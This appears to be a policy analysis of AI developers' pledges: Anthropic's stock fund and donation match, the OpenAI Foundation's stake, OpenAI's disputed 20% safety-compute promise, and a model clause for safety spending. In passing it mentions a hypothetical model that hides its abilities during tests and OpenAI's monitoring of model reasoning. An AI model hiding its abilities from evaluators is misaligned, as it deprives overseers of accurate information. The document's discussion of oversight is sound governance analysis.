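- Observer put the company's value at $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, using only shares outstanding after the offering. That implies about 13.1 billion shares, and makes the fund's block about 6.5%.

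The larger counts presumably include stock that Anthropic owes to employees and others but has not yet issued. Anthropic seems to have calculated the 5% on the larger count before the offering, which is more generous than using outstanding shares, since 5% of 13.1 billion would be only about 650 million. Someone drafting a share pledge can avoid this ambiguity by stating the number of shares.

If the 847 million shares are a fixed number, further share sales will dilute the fund's stake. Anthropic has about $900 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments, many of them running to 2045, so it may well sell more stock. If it raised $200 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the fund's 4.7% would become about 4.1%, and the fund would receive a smaller part of any later growth.

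Because Anthropic owns the fund, the first transfer is less of a gift than it sounds. If Larch moves 5 million of its own new shares into a company it owns, nobody outside Larch becomes richer. Under American accounting rules, shares that a subsidiary holds in its parent do not count as outstanding in the group's accounts. Other shareholders are diluted only when the fund sells the stock or gives it away. Until then, the transfer is like setting money aside in a labelled account.

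### Whether stockholders have approved the fund

The National reported in October that the fund was subject to shareholder approval. Accounts published after the IPO disagree about what has happened since. UA.News describes the fund as having received its 5%. Pollard, writing a day or so later, says Anthropic still plans to dedicate the shares, and Faisal writes that nobody has given any of the money yet. All three could be partly right, since Anthropic could have moved stock into its own LLC without any charity receiving money. None of them gives a date for a vote or a transfer, so the 5% is best treated as a promise until Anthropic publishes both dates.

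A vote would probably not be much of an obstacle, because a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. If Anthropic puts the fund to an ordinary vote now that it is listed, the founders can approve it without anyone else. The condition would then give outside investors little protection and would be a poor reason for a long delay.

### How far the 2% steps could go

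The fund's later growth depends heavily on the baseline share price from which gains are measured. UA.News gives this as the IPO price of $83. Investors in Anthropic's last private funding round, in May, paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, according to Protos. If Anthropic had used that price instead, the fund would have qualified for its first extra 2% at $88.35, which the shares passed on their first day of trading. That 2% would have been worth about $32 billion.

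A drafter also has to choose between measuring the company's total value and its share price. Suppose Larch's baseline is its $5 billion valuation, and it sells 50 million new shares at $50 each. The new cash raises its valuation by half, to $7.5 billion, so Larch reaches the first step even though no shareholder is richer. Measuring by share price avoids this, provided the pledge adjusts for stock splits. Anthropic split its stock ten for one in September 2026, which would have left an unadjusted baseline set before then ten times too high.

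The October wording does not specify how steps after the first are calculated. If each step adds 50% of the original baseline, or $41.50, the steps fall at $124.50, $166, $207.50 and $249. If each step is instead 50% above the one before, they fall at $124.50, $186.75 and about $280.

At $249 a share, three times the baseline, the fund reaches its fourth step if the steps are additive and could receive another 8% of the company. If the steps compound, it has passed only two and could receive another 4%. The table assumes that the board grants every step, that the fund starts with exactly 5%, and that nothing else dilutes its stake. It uses a baseline company value of $1.5 trillion.

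| Share price | Fund's stake if steps add | Value | Fund's stake if steps compound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $124.50 (1.5 times) | 7% | $158 billion | 7% | $158 billion |
| $166 (2 times) | 9% | $270 billion | 7% | $210 billion |
| $249 (3 times) | 13% | $585 billion | 9% | $405 billion |
| $830 (10 times) | 41% | $6.15 trillion | 15% | $2.25 trillion |

The published wording suggests that the steps add rather than compound. The Straits Times reports that the fund receives 2% for every 50% increase "above a baseline", and UA.News measures each rise against the IPO price. Both phrases suggest a fixed starting point, but they aren't conclusive, and the only published threshold is the first, which is the same on both readings. A second threshold of $166 would show that the steps add, while $186.75 would show that they compound.

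Under the additive rule, the fund would own 51% of Anthropic at 12.5 times the baseline, a value of about $19 trillion. Beyond that, each further rise would give the fund so much stock that the other shareholders' holdings would lose value. At 25 times the baseline, the rule would require more than the whole company. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their windfall function so that a firm's owners always gain from higher profit, and an additive rule without a ceiling eventually breaks that principle. Anthropic may never get near such a valuation, but a rule for a company that expects to transform the economy ought to work at that size. Compounding steps or a cap on the fund's stake would avoid the problem.

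Even at the first step, if the share price reached $124.50 and the board granted 2%, about $45 billion of value would pass to the fund at once. Unless investors had already allowed for this, the price might then drop by about $2.50, back below the threshold. The pledge should therefore state how long the price has to stay above a threshold, and whether the fund keeps the grant if the price later falls.

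All of this depends on the board, which may grant nothing. In that case, at three times the baseline the fund would hold only its original 5%, worth $225 billion, and on the additive reading the board would have withheld $360 billion. Anthropic has contrasted its plan with the escalating share awards that some companies give their executives. "We are instead directing that equity to the public benefit," it said, as quoted in Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*. But the plan is weaker than those awards in one respect, because an executive who meets the target normally has a contractual right to the shares, while the fund receives them only if the board agrees. For a sceptical reader, the first 5% is the promise, and the later steps deserve little weight until the board adopts a rule that binds it.

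### Matching employees' gifts

Anthropic's donation matching programme is older than the fund and gives the company less discretion over how much it contributes. When an employee donates vested (already earned) shares to charity, Anthropic adds three of its own for each donated share if the employee joined early, and one if the employee joined later. The cutoff is an offer letter dated 17 May 2024, according to Protos, which quotes the plan as giving newer staff "one non-voting share for each donated share equivalent".

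When an early employee gives 1,000 shares, charity therefore receives 4,000, and the other shareholders bear the cost of the extra 3,000. If a recent employee gives the same amount, charity receives 2,000. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares, about 3% of the company after the IPO, to match pledges that employees made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch's estimates of the pledges and the match imply that Anthropic will add about 2.3 shares for each one that employees give. If every pledge qualifies for one of the two matching rates, about two thirds of the pledged stock comes from employees whose pledges are matched 3 to 1. The programme therefore mostly rewards early staff for their generosity, and each share that new recruits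 pledge will add less to it.

Employees donated shares in August, and Anthropic settled its match in October by issuing about 28 million Class N shares, which it valued at $2 billion. Faisal's remark that nobody has given anything yet therefore does not hold for the match. But the shares issued are only about 5% of the number in reserve, and the rest depends on whether employees carry out their pledges once the restrictions on their shares end.

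The match can also make a company look less profitable. Anthropic recorded the $2 billion as an expense in the third quarter, although it paid no cash. If its operating costs included that sum, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit without it, instead of a $567 million loss. Issuing all 550 million shares at $88.91 each would create about $49 billion in expenses, compared with revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Weinberg drew attention to this cost in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* when Anthropic showed its figures to prospective investors.

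A developer's promise to match gifts in stock could cancel its promise to share net profit. If Larch matched employee gifts with $80 million of stock and counted the expense, its $70 million net profit would become a loss, and it would owe nothing under a 1% profit pledge. A developer that makes both promises should define profit as the amount before charitable expenses are deducted.

Pledging also gives employees some influence over the company. Anthropic has created Class E stock for its staff, which carries a vote on a few special matters but no claim on profits. Mowshowitz reports that an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who will gain less from a high share price, which seems sensible for a company that may have to choose between safety and profit. It also gives employees who want influence a non-charitable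 reason to pledge.

The match has a clear design advantage over the fund's later steps because its formula is fixed and it is triggered by employees' donations, which the board doesn't control. Its weakness is that the total depends on the plans of several thousand people, some of whom may change their minds when they see what their shares are worth.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

According to Faisal, Anthropic describes its fund as roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation. Both have the same basic asset, a large block of stock in one AI developer. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was valued at $130 billion at the recapitalisation, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Each further $100 billion in company value adds about $26 billion to the stake, before dilution.

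OpenAI pays for computing power partly by selling new stock, which dilutes the Foundation's stake. If new investors bought 10% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's 26% would become 23.4%. After several such rounds, the Foundation could be far richer but own a much smaller part of OpenAI. A pledge to keep "a quarter of the company" for the public would therefore need a right to receive extra shares whenever the company issues more.

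The Foundation's warrant requires the share price to rise more than tenfold over 15 years, which works out at a little under 17% a year. Many successful technology companies have grown faster than that for a few years, but few have kept it up for 15. If the price rose elevenfold by 2035 but fell back to eight times its starting level by 2040, the Foundation would apparently get nothing from the warrant. Because the condition uses the share price, OpenAI can't meet it just by selling more stock.

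Unlike Anthropic's fund, the Foundation has power over the company whose stock it holds. According to OpenAI's account of its structure, the Foundation can appoint and replace every director of the operating company. These rights are separate from its 26% stake, which would not be enough for control, so dilution reduces the Foundation's claim on the company's value without removing the rights.

In March 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, partly towards an earlier $25 billion commitment. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) lists areas including life sciences, jobs and the safety of AI models. One billion dollars is less than 1% of what the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth at the recapitalisation. A foundation can spend a stake only by selling shares, borrowing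 against them or receiving dividends, and companies that are still spending heavily on chips seldom pay dividends.

### The two designs compared

| | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5%, about 847 million shares | About 26% in October 2025 |
| Value at the start | About $70 billion at the IPO price | About $130 billion |
| Growth rule | 2% more for each 50% rise in value above the baseline | Warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
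| Discretion | Anthropic's board may refuse any step | The warrant is a right, but its size is unclear |
| Owner | An LLC that Anthropic wholly owns | The nonprofit itself |
| Voting power | None | Appoints and replaces OpenAI's directors |

OpenAI promises more at the outset, but Anthropic's fund could grow faster. If both companies' share prices tripled from the values in the table and neither issued more stock to investors, the Foundation's stake would be worth $390 billion. Anthropic's fund would be worth about $210 billion if the board refused every step, and about $570 billion if the steps are cumulative and the board granted them all. Both figures for Anthropic are slightly lower than the earlier ones because 847 million shares are about 4.7% of the company after the IPO, not 5%. The choice between the two designs therefore depends largely on how much one trusts Anthropic's board to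 give away stock it is free to keep.

That discretion could protect a developer that is still short of money after its valuation has risen by half. A compulsory gift of 2% could force such a developer to sell shares on bad terms or fall behind its rivals. But a pledge could address this risk more narrowly, for example by letting the board postpone a step for up to two years and requiring it to publish the reason. The fund would still get its shares, but later, and the board could not quietly let the promise lapse.

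The Foundation's votes create a conflict of interest, because a charity with nearly all its wealth in one developer gets richer when that developer's share price rises. If the directors it appointed delayed a dangerous model and the delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion at the $500 billion valuation, money it could have spent on medical research or on safety work elsewhere. Its mission may well justify the loss, but the directors would know exactly how large it was when they made the decision. Anthropic's fund has no votes, so it doesn't face this choice, although the company that owns it does. Selling some of the stock each year and investing the proceeds elsewhere would reduce the Foundation's conflict and leave it with something to spend if OpenAI failed.

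## Pledging a share of the budget or computing power to safety

Stock can fund safety research only after someone sells it. A developer can act sooner by promising its own safety researchers a share of its research budget or computing power ("compute"). OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, and people still disagree about exactly what it promised.

If Larch pledges $20 million of compute to its own safety research, the money stays inside the company, and the only record is Larch's log of which job ran on which chip. By contrast, a charity that received $20 million from Larch could confirm that the money arrived. Any job that Larch files under "safety" counts toward the pledge, so the pledge's value depends on the definition of safety work and the honesty of whoever applies it.

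Keeping safety work inside the company lets Larch's staff study a model months before its release, look at its inner workings and change how the company trains it. Outside safety researchers funded by grants are more independent but usually have less access.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. The team planned to build a system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

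OpenAI promised safety research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but did not specify how much it would provide each year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, quotes an unnamed source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

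The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" when it reported OpenAI's pledge in 2023. It wrote that the company was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have until 2027.

The difference is large for a company that keeps buying chips. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips when it makes the promise and doubles that number each year. Over four years it has 150,000 chip-years to use, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

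| Reading of the promise | Compute for safety over four years | Share of all compute in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original chips each year | 2,000 chip-years | 1.3% |
| 20% of the original chips each year | 8,000 chip-years | 5.3% |
| 20% of all chips each year | 30,000 chip-years | 20% |

The most generous reading gives safety research fifteen times as much computing power as the least generous one. If the developer waited until the fourth year, when it has 80,000 chips, it could satisfy the least generous reading by using all of them for safety research for nine days. "Secured" is also vague, since it may or may not cover chips ordered but not yet received.

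Readers also disagreed about who would get the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new Superalignment team its main bet and expected many other teams to contribute. Many readers took the promise to be for the Superalignment team, which OpenAI introduced in the same announcement. OpenAI also limited what counted toward the pledge by describing its work on the safety of current models, and on misuse, disinformation and bias, as additional to the new team's work.

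### What happened to the compute

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the same people said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. These sources all spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

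Leike's public statement when he resigned supports part of this account. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", though he gave no percentage. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips, which the team would not have needed to win if it had been guaranteed a fifth of the compute.

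That summer five senators wrote to OpenAI about the pledge. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, they asked what the company was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it was not, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company still upheld its promise to give 20% to "safety-related research over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg (2024). OpenAI wrote that it had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company. It repeated the 20% figure but did not say how much compute it had used.

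Altman repeated the pledge in a social media post, which NDTV reproduces, promising at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company". He left out the words "secured to date", so the promise sounded larger than the original. But he widened the purpose from one research problem to all safety efforts, which made the promise much easier to keep.

OpenAI was right that it had never promised the compute to a single team. Its claim that the promise had always covered safety in general is much harder to reconcile with the 2023 text, which treated work on current models as additional to the pledged work. If compute used for a filter that stops ChatGPT from helping fraudsters counts towards the 20%, OpenAI may have been meeting part of the pledge before announcing it.

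A 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that the team had received about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. The investigation draws on internal documents and interviews, but Tech Brew does not attribute this figure to either, so it is safest to treat it as resting on unnamed sources. The age of the hardware matters because a team's share of chips can overstate its share of computing power. If old chips do a third of the work of new ones, a team whose old chips make up 3% of the total has only about 1% of the computing power.

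All this is good evidence that the team got far less than a reasonable reader of the announcement would have expected. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because the four years run until July 2027 and the text doesn't rule out leaving most of the compute until the end. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how many chip-hours it has spent on superintelligence alignment since July 2023.

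### The proposal to spend a third

Three months after OpenAI's announcement, 25 researchers proposed a larger share for the whole industry. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

Bengio and colleagues argue that some risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control, are so large that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. Training bigger models does not reliably make them honest, predictable or easy to understand, so those qualities need research of their own. They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Researchers have done little work on many of the open questions, so more work has a fair chance of making progress.

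This is a strong case for spending much more on safety, but it doesn't establish that the share should be a third. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as "comparable" to what companies spend on making AI more capable. That would be true if another third went to something else, such as product design. If all the remaining money went to capability, safety would get half as much as capability. The figure is best read as a judgement that safety should be one of a developer's main activities.

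Their broad list of what the money should fund covers oversight of systems that can produce convincing but false output, interpretability, robustness (behaving predictably in new situations), reducing bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, ways of assessing risk to society, and defences against misuse. OpenAI's 2023 announcement put bias and misuse outside the new team's work, so a project on either could count towards the one-third target but would not have counted towards the original 20%.

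A list that long makes it easy to relabel ordinary work as safety work. Nearly every developer already trains its models to make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations, because customers want that. A developer could call this robustness research and report a large safety budget without changing what anyone does. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address a similar problem. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, and they expect companies to redescribe their work to escape the limit. The only simple definition that meets all their requirements counts everything an AI company does as capability work. That would give safety research no credit, so they exempt some narrow categories and prefer to err by counting harmless work as capability work.

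The same bias suits a safety pledge, so a developer should not count a project whose label is in doubt. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a check on the labels a company does apply. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it classifies as outside its capability work, chosen at random but weighted toward those that use more compute. If "making the coding assistant faster" appeared among them, readers would have reason to doubt the total, because that is capability work.

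Some research improves both safety and capability, and even honest accounting cannot separate the two. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI's announcement lists it among current alignment techniques, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. Dean and Larsen count any research that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This excludes some useful research, but the pledge is meant for work that a developer would not otherwise pay for.

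The strict rule would count building OpenAI's planned automated alignment researcher as capability work, although it was the team's central safety project. A system that can do alignment research as well as a person can probably do other AI research too. A sensible compromise is to exclude the compute used to train such a system and count the compute it later uses on alignment problems.

A more basic objection is that more spending may not lead to progress. Bengio and colleagues admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve these problems in time. A laboratory that had to go from 6% to 33% in a year might also waste much of the increase, since experienced safety researchers are scarce. It could easily fill its quota by running the same experiment on a bigger model. Raising the share gradually over several years would help. But the Superalignment team's experience suggests that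 money and chips can be the main constraint, since about 25 people had more ambitious ideas than their compute allowed them to try. Some of the research is also useful even if the central problem proves too hard. For example, a developer can use a good test for dangerous capabilities to decide when to stop.

A single developer that spent a third of its budget on safety might fall behind its rivals, as could a lone signatory of the Windfall Clause. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by addressing all major companies at once, but their proposal doesn't bind any of them. A company acting alone would make a more credible promise by pledging less than a third and strictly defining what counts toward it than by pledging the full third under a loose definition.

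### What developers and outsiders have disclosed

The most useful figures so far are those Anthropic published in September 2026. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called both estimates conservative because it had classed work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the week as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests among the safety work.

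One week is a short sample for measuring the share of compute used for safety, because the share can change even when the amount of safety work stays the same. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 units of compute on safety and 94 on other research in an ordinary week, a safety share of 6%. If it starts a large training run that needs 50 more units, the share falls to 4%, although safety research still uses 6 units. Anthropic published its 6% figure as a measurement, not as a minimum it promised to maintain. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

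The share of compute given to safety also tends to understate safety work that depends on people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. For example, if a laboratory spends $400 million on research compute and $100 million on researchers' pay, and safety takes 6% of the compute and a quarter of the pay, safety receives $49 million, or nearly 10% of the budget. This may change as AI systems do more of the research, because laboratories will then increasingly use chips in place of staff.

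Nobody outside the companies has a reliable count of safety staff either. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is about 3.4%, even though the count included temporary safety fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward. Glass.ai probably missed others with vague job titles.

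OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Mint that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that the count of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the true number because safety work is part of all its key teams. That may well be true, but any company could say the same, and outsiders have no way to derive a figure from it.

A separate 20% figure, unrelated to the 2023 pledge, appeared in August 2026. OpenAI had begun to monitor its most capable models more closely, using systems that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this adds compute equal to roughly 20% of that used for the monitored inference (running trained models). OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute this is. If the monitored inference were a tenth of OpenAI's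 total compute, the monitoring would add about 2%.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Anthropic, one week in July 2026) | Compute for safety work, without mixed work | Compute for AI research |
| 12% (Anthropic, same week) | Compute for safety work, without mixed work | Compute for research that AI carried out |
| About 3.4% (four developers, early 2026) | People in safety jobs, broadly defined | All employees |
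| About 20% (OpenAI, August 2026) | Compute for monitoring | Inference that OpenAI monitors |

These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI's 20% could easily be a smaller share of its compute than Anthropic's 6% is of Anthropic's. Even careful reporters confuse the terms. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes 6–12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" as going to "safety monitoring", but the percentages refer only to research compute, and most of what Anthropic counted was not monitoring.

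Dean and Larsen propose that each company regularly publish how it divides its compute, with separate entries for serving customers, misuse filters, capability research, other research and idle chips. This would make companies easier to compare. In their invented example, capability research takes 64% of a company's compute, while other research and misuse filters take 4% each. The company could truthfully report its safety share as 4% of all compute, 6% of research compute or, counting the filters, 8% of all compute.

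Safety's share of research compute can also rise because capability research shrinks. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow down by moving compute from capability research to customers and safety. In their second example, capability research falls to 19% of all compute and other research rises to 11%. If all of that other research were safety work, safety's share of research compute would jump from 6% to 37%, above the one-third target, although the number of chips it used would have less than tripled. In this case the smaller denominator reflects a real change of priorities. But a company could get much the same percentage by reclassifying capability research as customer service, so a pledge has to define the denominator as carefully as it defines safety.

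### How one laboratory can report 3%, 12% or 25%

Suppose Larch spends $600 million a year on compute, with $400 million going to research and development and $200 million to serving customers. Four kinds of work could arguably count as safety.

| Work | Compute | Share of all compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | $18 million | 3% | 3% |
| Filters that block misuse by customers | $30 million | 5% | 8% |
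| Testing models before release | $24 million | 4% | 12% |
| Training models to be more reliable | $78 million | 13% | 25% |

Larch can accurately report 3%, 12% or 25% for the same year. It can report an even higher figure by changing the denominator. The filters run on customers' requests, so their cost belongs to the $200 million that Larch spends on serving customers. But if Larch adds that cost to its other safety spending and divides the $150 million total by its $400 million research budget, it gets 37.5%. It could then claim to have exceeded the one-third target while using 4.5% of its research compute for alignment and interpretability.

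Reliability training has the weakest claim to count as safety work. A customer who uses Larch's model to draft contracts will pay more for one that makes fewer mistakes, so Larch would do this work without any pledge. The filters protect the public, but the computing power they use depends on how much Larch sells. If sales doubled, and computing for filters and other customer uses doubled too, the 12% figure would rise to 12.75%, while alignment and interpretability research would fall from 3% to 2.25% of all compute. A pledge based on the 12% figure would therefore reward Larch for growing even as the share of its compute spent on safety research fell.

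Testing is the hardest to classify. Developing a new test for whether a model can hide its abilities is research that other developers can use. Running last year's tests on this year's model is necessary but routine. If a pledge counted those routine tests, Larch would look safer simply because it released more models. It would be reasonable to count new testing methods but not routine tests.

### A model clause

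The clause below uses 10% as a placeholder. For Larch, that would be $40 million of its $400 million in research compute, more than twice what it now spends on alignment and interpretability. The definition excludes filters, monitoring and routine testing, which Larch should still pay for and report on separate lines.

The denominator has to include compute that Larch rents or uses through other companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could otherwise do restricted work on machines its auditors never see. For a safety pledge, hidden capability research would be left out of the denominator, which would overstate the safety share. The rules on timing and refused requests respond to OpenAI's case, where the company could always delay providing the compute. Compute is also of little use to a team with nobody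 to run the experiments, so a developer might add a similar clause for researchers' pay.

1. **Promise.** In each calendar year from 2027 to 2030, Larch will use at least 10% of its Research Compute for Safety Research.
2. **Denominator.** Research Compute means all computing power that Larch, its subsidiaries and its contractors use on Larch's behalf, except for serving customers and checking their requests for misuse. It includes rented computing power and any that Larch acquires after making this promise. It does not include idle chips.
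3. **Numerator.** Safety Research means research whose main purpose is to understand how AI systems work internally, to keep them under human control, or to develop new ways of finding dangerous abilities and unintended goals. Computing power counts only when Larch uses it, not when Larch reserves it.
4. **Exclusions.** Safety Research does not include misuse filters, the monitoring of AI systems in use, routine tests before release, cybersecurity, legal compliance, or training that makes a product more accurate or useful. Larch will not count work that serves safety and capability equally, or work whose classification is in doubt.
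5. **Unit.** Larch will measure computing power in chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of each type of chip. It will publish the conversion rates before the year begins.
6. **Period.** Larch will use at least 8% of its Research Compute for Safety Research in every quarter. If it misses the annual 10%, it will make up the missing chip-hours by the following 30 June, in addition to what it owes for the new year. A surplus in one year does not reduce what Larch owes in the next.
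7. **Requests.** While the share for the year to date is below 10%, Larch will not refuse computing power to a Safety Research project on the ground that other work needs it.
8. **Changes.** Larch may change these definitions only from the start of a calendar year. For that year it will publish its share under both the old and the new definitions, and it will meet the 10% under both.

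## Choosing recipients and who decides

A developer that pledges a safety budget keeps the money in its own laboratory. One that gives away profit or stock has to choose among people with very different claims on it, and to settle who makes that choice. When Anthropic announced its fund, it said only that it "might explore" large donations to established nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people.

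### Outside safety researchers

Outside researchers can publish findings that embarrass a developer, and they can compare several developers' models. Funding 2,000 of them at $300,000 each would cost $600 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic's fund was worth at the IPO price.

Developers' grants for this work have been small so far. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research run by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic has a $5 million programme for independent research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. The two total $12.5 million, about what Anthropic owes its suppliers for an hour and a half of computing. Taylor lists independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research among the things the OpenAI Foundation will fund, but gives no amount.

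Subjects close to AI safety have attracted more money than safety research itself. Anthropic has promised $200 million for research on AI and jobs. Ten independent foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) describes it as a five-year programme covering democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. The next large sums for safety research may come from Anthropic's staff. UA.News relays interviews suggesting that much of their donated stock will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that favours causes with measurable results.

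A developer's money may distort the research it funds. Suppose Larch provides 60% of a small laboratory's budget, and the laboratory discovers that Larch's newest model hides its abilities during tests. The laboratory's director might keep quiet without being asked, knowing that Larch will decide on next year's grant. Medicine has had this problem for decades. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers were about a third more likely than others to reach conclusions favourable to the sponsor. Part of that gap may exist because companies sponsor their most promising products, but it is large enough to worry about.

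Dependence can also influence which questions researchers ask. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofit organisations at Cornell University, warns in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that nonprofits tend to reshape their programmes to suit whoever has money. Researchers who refuse a developer's grants may still depend on its success. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, formed Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Pollard reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. That removes a private motive, but some of the money available for criticising Anthropic may still depend on its share price.

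Pooled funds reduce any one donor's power over a recipient. If Larch pays 60% of the laboratory's budget directly and then leaves, the laboratory loses most of its staff. If a pool pays that 60% and Larch supplies a fifth of the pool, the laboratory loses only 12% of its budget when Larch leaves. Pooling helps less when every donor is a developer, since they may all dislike the same finding. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started such a pool, the AI Safety Fund, in 2023 with a little over $10 million, some of it from charities. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, has managed the fund directly since 2025, when the outside administrator closed. Humanity AI is a better model, because a separate nonprofit, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, oversees its pooled money and hires its director.

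A stricter option is blind allocation, in which reviewers choose projects without knowing which donor will pay for each, and donors never learn who applied and was turned down. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project partly resembles this, since OpenAI said its money would not influence how the fund selects projects. Researchers will eventually learn the donors' names, but hiding the applications from a developer prevents it from quietly punishing a critic.

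Neither arrangement helps if the developer can stop publication. A grant contract should let researchers publish without the developer's approval, perhaps after 30 days' notice when a result exposes a flaw that criminals could use. It should also protect the researchers' access to the models. Otherwise, Larch could end an awkward project by closing their account while continuing to pay the grant.

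### Users

A developer can reach its users easily, and their payments and conversations help to build the product. But they already get to use the product in return. The heaviest users also tend to be companies and well-paid professionals, so a rebate proportional to use would go largely to recipients who don't need it.

Free access is hard to distinguish from a sales promotion. Anthropic is initially offering 10,000 scientists free access to Claude, and research teams can get free or discounted subscriptions for up to a year. A laboratory that has built its methods around Claude by then will probably pay to keep it. Anthropic lists discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions among the activities that have for-profit value. Its Claude Corps scheme pays fellows to help nonprofits use AI. According to Fortune (2026), the scheme also gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each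 and free Claude credits. The cash grants would total at least $4 million.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* shows the same tension within one programme. The fund's first $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations as unrestricted grants averaging about $195,000. The next $9.5 million supports groups that use AI, for example to match existing drugs with rare diseases or to train local journalists. The Foundation owns about a quarter of a company that sells AI, so it has a financial interest in wider AI use, even if these projects are excellent. The unrestricted grants are easier to defend because recipients can spend them on needs unrelated to AI, such as a food bank's rent.

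### Workers whom AI displaces

People who lose their jobs to AI have perhaps the strongest moral claim, since they lose out from a change that makes others richer. But they are hard to identify. If an insurer has a bad year, buys a language model and dismisses 500 clerks, some of those clerks would have lost their jobs anyway. Graduates the insurer would have hired if it hadn't bought the model don't appear on any list. Wolfolds finds the research on cash payments encouraging, but thinks working out who has been affected by AI may be the harder problem.

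The United States faced the same difficulty with imports. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, groups of workers had to petition the Department of Labor and show that foreign competition had contributed to their dismissal. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. An AI fund could avoid case-by-case proof by paying anyone who loses a job in a listed occupation. Workers would get the money quickly, although some of it would go to people whom AI had not harmed.

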